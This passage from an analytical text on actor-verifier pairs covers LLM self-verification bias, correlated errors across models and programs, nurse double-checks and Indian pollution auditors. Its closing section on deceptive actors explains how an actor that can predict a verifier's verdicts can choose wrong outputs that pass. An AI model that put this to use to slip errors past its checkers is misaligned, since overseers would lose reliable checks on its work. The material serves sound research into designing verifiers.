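The way a builder presents the work to the verifier also affects how well the verifier judges it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code they had written, either in a new conversation or in the one where they had written it. In a new conversation, a working piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89% and 92%, mostly because the models rated faulty code higher. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

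Their result is a reason to follow the third step of the procedure literally. Developers often test a verifier on a fixed set of other people's outputs, where Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be weak or absent. Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy for this bias but only a partial one for the problems with self-checking, because Jin and colleagues used new conversations throughout and still found that models favoured their own errors.

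### Stronger actors make errors that are harder to catch

Replacing the actor with a better one also makes the old measurements obsolete. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, paired 15 language models as actors with the same 15 as verifiers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak actor, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The comparison used problems that every actor had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to the stronger actor failing only on harder problems.

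The researchers' explanation is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. A stronger model that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so the result reads like a correct solution. The researchers used another model to look for surface errors and found fewer as the actors improved.

Rajput and colleagues found the same pattern with a different verifier, GPT-4o mini, when they changed only the size of the actor. The false-accept rate rose from 12% for the smallest actor, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 55% for one with 14 billion, and roughly levelled off among the largest.

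Suppose someone measures a verifier's true-accept rate at 90% and its false-accept rate at 32% with an actor that is right 70% of the time. Released accuracy is 87%. They then upgrade to an actor that is right 90% of the time, and the true-accept rate doesn't change. If the false-accept rate is still 32%, released accuracy will rise to 96%. But if the false-accept rate has risen to 83%, as in the Qwen2.5-72B example, released accuracy will rise only to 91%, and the verifier will add less than one point to the actor's own accuracy.

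A stronger verifier can recover much of the loss. On harder maths problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 reduced the false-accept rate from 42% to about 5%. Rajput and colleagues object that GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which causes unnecessary retries in a system that generates a new answer after every rejection. But GPT-4.1 worked well as a gate. Their figures imply that it accepted about 85% of correct answers, and that around 96% of the answers it accepted were correct.

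Upgrading the actor and verifier to the same stronger model is less promising. Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and closely related models, and slightly fewer of those from other model families. Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current verifiers should catch more mistakes. But the best current actors also make subtler ones, so these results give no reason to assume that the gap has closed.

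### A worked case with retail agents

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) provides nearly all the figures needed to judge a real actor-verifier pair. The actors were language-model agents handling simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and changes to orders. After each episode, the same model read up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete. It could not see the shop's database, which the researchers used to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

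| Outcome | Episodes | Rejected | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 92 | 16 | 76 |
| Agent failed | 137 | 83 | 54 |
| Total | 229 | 99 | 130 |

The agents succeeded in 92 of 229 episodes, or 40%. The verifier's true-accept rate was 83% (76 of 92) and its false-accept rate was 39% (54 of 137), so its likelihood ratio was about 2.1. Of the episodes it did not reject, 58% were successes. In six of the 54 failures it passed, the agent had never claimed to be finished. Excluding those six raises the 58% to at most 61%.

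An increase from 40% to 58% for less than a cent per episode is good value, but it would still be a mistake to rely on the result. Reaching 95% with these agents and the same true-accept rate would have required the verifier to pass no more than four of the 137 failures. With losses counted as before, this pair is the best choice only if a wrong release is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times as bad as a withheld case. Below that range it is better to release everything, and above it to release nothing.

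The 39% false-accept rate is itself uncertain. A standard confidence interval for 54 out of 137 is about 32% to 48%, and it treats the episodes as independent even though they came from only 16 tasks. The figure also averages over six models, each checking its own work. Without a verifier, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 64% of comparable episodes and Qwen Turbo in 6%. Adding the verifier reduced wrong releases by 70 percentage points for Qwen Turbo, out of a possible 94 or so. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reduced them by 6 points out of a possible 36, and the interval around that estimate included zero. These are rough comparisons between separate runs, but they suggest that the verifier worked least well for the strongest actor. Someone deploying DeepSeek V4 Pro should not expect the average false-accept rate to apply.

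Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set of airline bookings. The verifier again rejected 61% of failures (25 of 41), but it also rejected 7 of the 17 successes, so its likelihood ratio fell to 1.5. Accuracy rose from 29% to only 38%.

### Strict verifiers that cannot tell good from bad

A verifier can catch every error by rejecting everything. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, showed how easily a developer could build such a verifier by accident. They had verifiers review an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out, and varied how many actions a verifier saw at once, from one to eight. Reviewing more actions at once takes less compute per action and seems to give the verifier more context.

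For each test case, they took a correct plan and made a copy with one wrong action that the shop's software would still have allowed, such as an exchange for an item the customer had not asked for. The plans were otherwise identical, so the researchers could compare how often a verifier rejected the wrong plan with how often it rejected the correct one. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B on retail tasks. The last two columns apply the gate formula to an actor that is right 70% of the time.

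| Actions reviewed at once | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Coverage | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 48% | 85% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 35% | 91% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 16% | 84% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 5% | 83% |

When the verifier reviews eight actions at a time, it catches 97% of bad plans, the highest rate in the second column, but releases almost nothing. The second column alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing how many actions to review at once. The 83% in the last row is also very uncertain, since the verifier accepted only two of the 31 good plans.

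Stronger models also had this problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed one action at a time, it rejected 98.5% of bad plans and only one in 31 good plans. When it reviewed eight at a time, it rejected every plan, good and bad, as did three of the other five verifiers. Han and colleagues score verifiers by the share of bad plans rejected minus the share of good plans rejected, which equals the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate. A verifier that rejects everything or accepts everything scores zero.

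Missing information caused much of this over-rejection. An agent normally looks up an order, then acts on the result. A verifier that reviews eight planned actions together sees the lookups but not their results, so it can't confirm that the later actions are right. The verifiers rejected plans for this reason despite instructions not to. When the researchers supplied the missing results, Llama's rejection rate for good eight-action plans fell from 94% to 29%. Adding a similar amount of meaningless text did not produce a comparable drop. Before replacing a verifier that rejects too many good plans, a builder should check whether it has the information it needs.

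The effect was less extreme in a second set of tasks, which involved several apps and had 200 good plans to test instead of 31. Claude's score fell from 0.66 at one action to 0.29 at eight. The errors in both sets were artificial, so the experiment is better evidence of how verifiers respond to missing information than of how many real mistakes they would catch.

Verifiers that are computer programs can also be strict in this way. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs to check agents' work. On tasks that involved changing the state of a system, the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted none of the benchmark's attack cases, so they would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of attacks. But they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

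### Why the rates can change once the parts work together

Both rates can change in operation even if a developer has measured them properly, especially if a person does the checking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

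A test set with many errors gives a narrow interval for a human verifier's false-accept rate, but it also keeps the verifier more alert than real work will. Suppose the actor is wrong 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs. If the false-accept rate were 7%, as measured in the test, about one released output in 1,300 would be wrong. If it rose to 30% in real work, about one in 310 would be wrong. The pair would still improve on the actor alone, but by much less than the test suggested.

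In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people missed rare targets because they had become more willing to decide that nothing was there, not because they had become worse at seeing them. Brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped them stay careful when targets became rare again, which is one argument for planting known errors in a checker's work. A language model that judges each output in a new conversation has no memory of how rare errors have been, so it can't become less careful in the same way. The effect remains a concern wherever a person gives final approval.

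People may also take less care because they know someone else is checking. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. One of his reasons is shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the others. Another is overcompensation, where an organisation takes greater risks because it believes its extra protection makes them safe.

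Both can happen in an actor-verifier pair. An employee who enters payments may stop rereading them because a colleague will check them, while the colleague approves them quickly because the employee is usually careful. If the actor's accuracy in the running example fell from 70% to 60% and the verifier's false-accept rate rose from 10% to 20%, released accuracy would fall from 95% to 87%. The people involved might not notice either change. Sagan's argument implies the direction of such changes but not their size. A builder can measure the size only by labelling a fresh sample from the working pair after both parts have had time to adapt to each other.

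## Finding out whether the two fail on the same cases

A false-accept rate measured on the actor's own errors already includes every error the actor and verifier share. But a builder can measure it only after choosing a verifier, and a single rate does little to explain why the verifier accepts those errors. In practice, people choose a verifier that looks independent of the actor, such as a model from another company or a colleague in another office, and hope it fails on different cases.

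### Three things called independence

People use "independence" to mean three different things. Two parts have separate origins if different people made them without conferring. They have separate evidence if they work from different information, as when one clerk reads an invoice and another phones the supplier. Their failures are statistically independent if one part is exactly as likely to fail on the cases the other gets wrong as on the rest. Only statistical independence allows a builder to multiply the two error rates to get the rate at which both parts fail.

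Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that writers on software reliability use the word "independence" loosely. Early practitioners kept programming teams from talking to each other, and seem to have assumed that programs written separately would also fail independently.

### Why separate origins do not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. In one of their examples, two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always tossed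 under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They actually do so in 26%, the average of 16% (40% × 40%) and 36% (60% × 60%).

Now replace the coins with programs and the conditions with inputs. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on it. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

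chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, separately written programs fail together more often than their error rates imply. This result is an average over all the pairs teams might produce, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs.

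The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In a worked example from Littlewood and colleagues, no program fails on 99% of inputs, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the rest. A typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs with independent failures would both fail on about 0.003%, but in this example both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many. When one program fails on an input, the other also fails 64% of the time.

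Hard questions can also make an actor and the verifier that inspects its work fail on the same cases, even if the two have nothing else in common. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the actor in the running example is wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. The verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers to easy questions and 18% of wrong answers to hard ones. On a test set with equal numbers of these two kinds of wrong answer, its false-accept rate is 10%. But 25 of the actor's 30 errors per 100 cases are on hard questions, so the verifier accepts 15% of the actor's errors, and released accuracy is 93% instead of 95%.

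Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB:

chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the condition that makes tails more likely for one coin makes it less likely for the other, two tails come up in only 24% of tosses, which is better than if the coins were independent. A designer should therefore look for a verifier that does well on the cases where the actor tends to fail. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating the difficulty of an input takes many separately written programs, which nobody could afford in 2001. Language models make this cheaper because a builder can run the actor and the verifier many times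 on each test question and compare where each tends to fail.

### How much error two parts can share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap in quantities that a builder can measure. Suppose two judges assess the same false claims. The first accepts a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. Then:

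shared error = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The two error rates also limit the overlap, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ shared error ≤ min(p1, p2)

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. That figure can rise to as much as 5%, when the better judge errs only where the other does. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises it to about 2.5%, five times the figure under independence.

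Detecting such a difference takes a fair number of labelled cases. In a sample of 1,000 false claims, these judges should share about five errors if they are independent and could share up to 50 if they are not, so finding 15 would be strong evidence of dependence. In a sample of 100, independent judges would share half an error on average, so finding one or two would prove little.

The same formula covers an actor and a verifier if each question has one plausible wrong answer. Here p1 is how often the actor gives the wrong answer, and p2 is how often the verifier would accept that answer if shown it on every question. Dividing the shared error by p1 gives the false-accept rate on the actor's errors. The table applies this to the running example, with p1 at 30%, p2 at 10% and the true-accept rate at 90%.

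| Correlation between errors | False-accept rate on the actor's errors | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 90% |
| 0.51 (the highest possible) | 33% | 86% |

A correlation measures the average overlap, but the shared errors may be mostly of one kind. Suppose a fifth of the actor's errors fall in a blind spot of the verifier. Out of 30 wrong outputs, the verifier accepts all 6 in the blind spot and 10% of the other 24, or 8.4 in total, and released accuracy falls from about 95% to 88%. Training the verifier to catch all of the other 24 would raise released accuracy to only 91%. In this example, a blind spot covering little more than 1% of the actor's errors is enough to push released accuracy below 95%.

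Sorting the accepted errors by kind is therefore worthwhile. A verifier that accepts 28% of each kind of error needs to be better in general, while one that accepts all errors of one kind and 10% of the rest needs a specific remedy, such as a separate check for that kind.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways controlled signals in the Gothenburg area with two separately written programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. This setup pairs an actor with a blind verifier, and the red lights are the safe state. Its safety depends on the two programs rarely making the same mistake, which engineers had mostly assumed rather than tested.

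*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all the programs. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

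Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment, calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The programmers seemed to make the same mistakes because they found the same things hard. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers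 which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Redundancy still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for a majority vote of three. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not reliably predict how a particular group will perform.

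### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, an originator of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They objected to the small problem, the 200 acceptance tests and the lack of a strict protocol for communication. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and their own experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults.

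Knight and Leveson's 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, points out that the UCLA experiments counted identical faults and did not test whether failures were independent. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it, even though Kelly was one of the researchers and the process resembled UCLA's. Knight and Leveson agreed that their own procedures would not be good enough for life-critical software, but nobody had shown that stricter procedures reduce shared failures.

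The reply is convincing on independence, but one of Joseph's objections still matters for an actor and a verifier. He noted that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors, whereas the experiment counted any joint failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a flight computer, which must keep working, but a railway signal can turn red when the results differ, so two different wrong results cause a delay rather than a collision. For a pair that can stop safely when its members disagree, the rate of joint failure is an upper limit on the rate of similar errors.

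### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

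Changing the company or the programming language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

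Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. Most groups never failed, but judging from the figures, those that did averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum. Voting apparently removed the failures that only one program had, but almost none of the shared failures when two of the three programs had the same fault.

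### When two language models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem on multiple-choice questions, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

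Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But the overlap is much too large to ignore when one model checks another.

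Suppose two models answer four-option questions without seeing each other's answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, both would be wrong in 9% of cases and would give the same wrong answer in a third of those, so they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. If they instead gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, their accuracy when they agreed would fall to 90%. If hard questions also raised the share of cases where both were wrong from 9% to 20%, it would fall to 83%. Kim and colleagues' agreement rates cover only how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so a builder also has to measure how often both are wrong.

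### Does a different model family help?

People often recommend pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdicts from two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

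| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared error, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shared error, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families reduced the correlation with both probes, but it barely changed the shared error. About half of the shared error came from the identity's p1p2 term, which doesn't depend on correlation, so a modest fall in ρ lowered the shared error by only about one percentage point. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and choosing a verifier by family alone would miss most of that variation.

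This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family. But their verifiers judged solutions that a model had written, while Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. A verifier may too readily accept reasoning that resembles its own, so using another family may help mainly by avoiding this bias, and less by adding different knowledge. Neither study tests that directly, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output.

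### A check that needs no labels

Measuring shared error normally takes labelled cases, which are scarce in operation. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave both models pairs of complementary claims, with exactly one true claim in each pair. One claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is false.

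Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves that shared error is at least 6%. The check does not count the other 4, because at least one model rejects the true claim. When both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as if both were right.

Better analysis of the same verdicts can't remove this limit. If the true claim in such a pair were false and the false one true, the models' answers would be the same, but their shared error would be a shared success. Without labels or further assumptions, the only upper bound on shared error is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

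How much the check finds depends on the models. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of the shared error in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. Models trained to be consistent contradict themselves less, so they can do better on the check without sharing fewer errors. The check can therefore give good reason to reject a pair of models that share many contradictions, but not to trust a pair just because they share few. The complementary claims also have to be well formed, because if both were true, correct models would look wrong.

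Confidence scores can help find errors that the two share. About 10% of the claims that both logistic probes accepted were false. When the researchers ranked these claims by the confidence of the less certain probe, 23% of the least certain tenth were false. A reviewer with time to check only a few agreed answers would do better to start with the least certain ones than to pick at random.

### Nurses who check each other's doses

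Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The observers recorded whether the second nurse checked independently or was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. A reviewer who did not know how nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

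The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses. Nurses double-checked more than 93% of them, but only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one. Someone auditing the signatures would have seen high compliance. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, points out that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent.

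Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between required double-checks and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which is a lot of time for an uncertain benefit.

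Where the rules did not require a second check, nurses chose to make one for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they thought worthwhile, or more careful nurses may have asked for more checks. An observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a simulated setting. Independent double-checking improved error detection for experienced nurses but not for nurses early in their careers, apparently because independence does little for a checker who doesn't know enough to spot the error. It also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. The paper warns of social loafing too, which is much like the shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

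A verifier can miss an error even when it checks the right item. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and had not noticed the error.

### What lowers shared error in practice

Separate evidence is the most likely to work, because it can change which cases are hard. A second clerk who rereads a forged invoice will probably accept it, however careful the clerk is, but one who phones the supplier on a known number has a good chance of discovering the forgery. Aircraft designers use this idea when they install instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues call it functional diversity and say it is widespread. The disappointing results of the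 experiments with programs don't count against it, because those experiments tested different authors and languages, not different evidence.

A smaller change to the evidence sometimes helps too. In an experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs on which the 1986 programs had failed. The chance that a program failed again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. A builder might similarly give the verifier a reworded question or a reordered document, but would need to test whether this helps with the errors that matter.

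Giving the verifier a different method is useful only if it then tends to fail on different cases from the actor. Ron and colleagues' agents wrote in three languages but often took the same geometric shortcut, and a wrong formula is still wrong after it is translated from Python into Rust. A verifier that placed thousands of points inside a circle and tested them would be slower, but it would not need that shortcut. To check a summary of a contract, the verifier could start by listing the obligations in the contract, instead of starting from the summary and looking for support.

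The easiest change is to hide the first answer from the verifier. Westbrook and colleagues found that almost none of the nurses they observed checked independently, which suggests that a rule telling people to do so is not enough. The form or screen should make priming difficult, for example by withholding the first nurse's figure until the second has entered one.

None of these measures corrects a mistake in the instructions that both parts follow. Some of the coding agents' failures came from an ambiguity in how the specification defined angles, and a verifier that read the specification the same way would have approved the result. Keeping the parts separate can make such mistakes harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft partly because it would have restricted communication between software and system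 engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. A sensible compromise is to let everyone question the instructions together, then separate the actor and verifier when they work on a case.

### When a more accurate verifier is better than a more different one

Gorbett and colleagues also compared their probes with the models' direct answers. The mass-mean probe reduced shared error from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, which lowered the product p1p2 from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, so the probes' errors were no more independent than those in the direct answers.

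The identity shows how far a verifier's accuracy can compensate for correlation with the actor's errors. Suppose again that the actor is wrong 30% of the time. One verifier would accept the wrong answer on 10% of questions, and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the actor's. Another would accept it on 5%, but with a correlation of 0.3. Both accept about 15% of the actor's errors, so in this example halving the verifier's error rate makes up for tripling the correlation.

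A sufficiently accurate verifier will always share fewer errors with the actor than a less accurate but independent one, because shared error can't exceed the verifier's own error rate. In the running example, the independent verifier shares errors with the actor in 3% of cases. A verifier that would accept the wrong answer on fewer than 3% of all questions must share fewer, even if the actor also gets all of those questions wrong. It also has to accept as many correct outputs, or coverage may fall too much to justify the gain in accuracy.

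When a verifier's extra accuracy is on questions the actor already answers correctly, it matters less than whether the two fail on different questions. A better model is likely to improve first on easy questions, many of which the actor already gets right. If the verifier's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but it improves only on questions the actor gets right, both still fail on the same 3% of questions, and the pair releases as many wrong answers as before.

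A blind spot can make the less accurate verifier the better choice. If a verifier misses the fifth of the actor's errors that fall in its blind spot but catches all the rest, the released accuracy is only 91%. A verifier that accepts 15% of every kind of error gives 93%.

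## Dealing with an actor or verifier that may deceive

If a verifier misses a certain kind of error, and a fifth of an honest actor's errors are of that kind, the damage is limited because the actor makes them only by accident. A deceptive actor that knows about this weakness can make all its wrong outputs of that kind. What the actor knows about the verifier, and what each of them gains from a bad release, then matter more than the errors they share by accident.

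### When the actor chooses its errors

The verifier in the running example accepts 10% of wrong outputs on average. Suppose the actor can tell which wrong outputs will pass and submits no other wrong ones. The pair then releases 63 correct outputs and all 30 wrong ones, so 68% of released outputs are correct. That is slightly worse than the 70% the actor would achieve with no verifier, because the only outputs the verifier withholds are seven correct ones.

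With an actor that may deceive, the verifier has to be judged by its worst-case acceptance rather than its average false-accept rate. Worst-case acceptance is the chance that the verifier accepts the most convincing wrong output the actor can find, and it can be much higher than the average. Suppose the actor can think of k wrong answers to each question, the verifier has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, and the actor can predict its verdicts. The chance that at least one wrong answer would pass is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

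| Wrong answers to choose from | Chance that at least one passes | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% |
| 10 | 65% | 76% |
| 22 | 90% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 68% |

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers on average and its errors are independent, an actor that can predict its verdicts needs only 22 wrong answers to have about a 90% chance of finding one that passes. Lowering the false-accept rate to 1% raises that number to about 230, which a program can often generate in minutes. The actor can predict the verdicts if it has a copy of the verifier or has seen enough of its past decisions. Submitting one answer after another until something passes would have much the same effect.

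A deceptive actor can also choose when to be wrong. A clerk who plans to steal may enter thousands of correct payments first. Testing the checker on the clerk's typing errors wouldn't measure how often it misses theft. Released accuracy counts every error equally, so it would still be 99.99% if the only wrong payment in 10,000 emptied the account.

The safest defense against a deceptive actor is a check that no wrong output can pass. For example, anyone who multiplies two proposed factors of 8,051 will reject every false pair, so the actor's motives don't matter. Most work has no such check, and its verifier may also have a motive to deceive.

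### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

A verifier that approves whatever the actor submits returns the running example to 70%. A corrupt verifier can also threaten to reject good work unless someone pays it. Better training won't fix either problem, because the verifier may already be able to judge the work correctly.

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were verifiers with a motive to approve. From 1996, the state's most polluting industrial plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Because each plant chose and paid its own auditor, auditors who reported high readings risked losing customers. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking all the required samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

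*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 plants. About half stayed in the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

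Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the usual system. For airborne particles, the auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, in the top quarter of the legal range, while 19% of the repeat readings fell there.

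The next table combines all the pollutants. Its figures are approximate because they are based on the assumptions that the repeat readings are correct and that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
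| Reports of "within the limit" that were true | 66% | 92% |

On these assumptions, the auditors' false-accept rate fell from about 65% to 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations when someone else assigned and paid them, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the drop. A firm's false-accept rate under one system would have been a very poor estimate of its rate under the other.

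Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

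Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one separately. They argue that each change depends on the others. Repeat readings would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples, and a plant could offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody rechecked the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped on their own. Some false reporting continued after the reform. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39% were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings at the same group of plants.

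### Verifiers who want the opposite

The reform made auditors closer to neutral. A builder might go further and choose a verifier that wants the actor's output to fail. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a related question mathematically, in which a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Both know more than the decision maker, but each wants to pull the decision in a particular direction.

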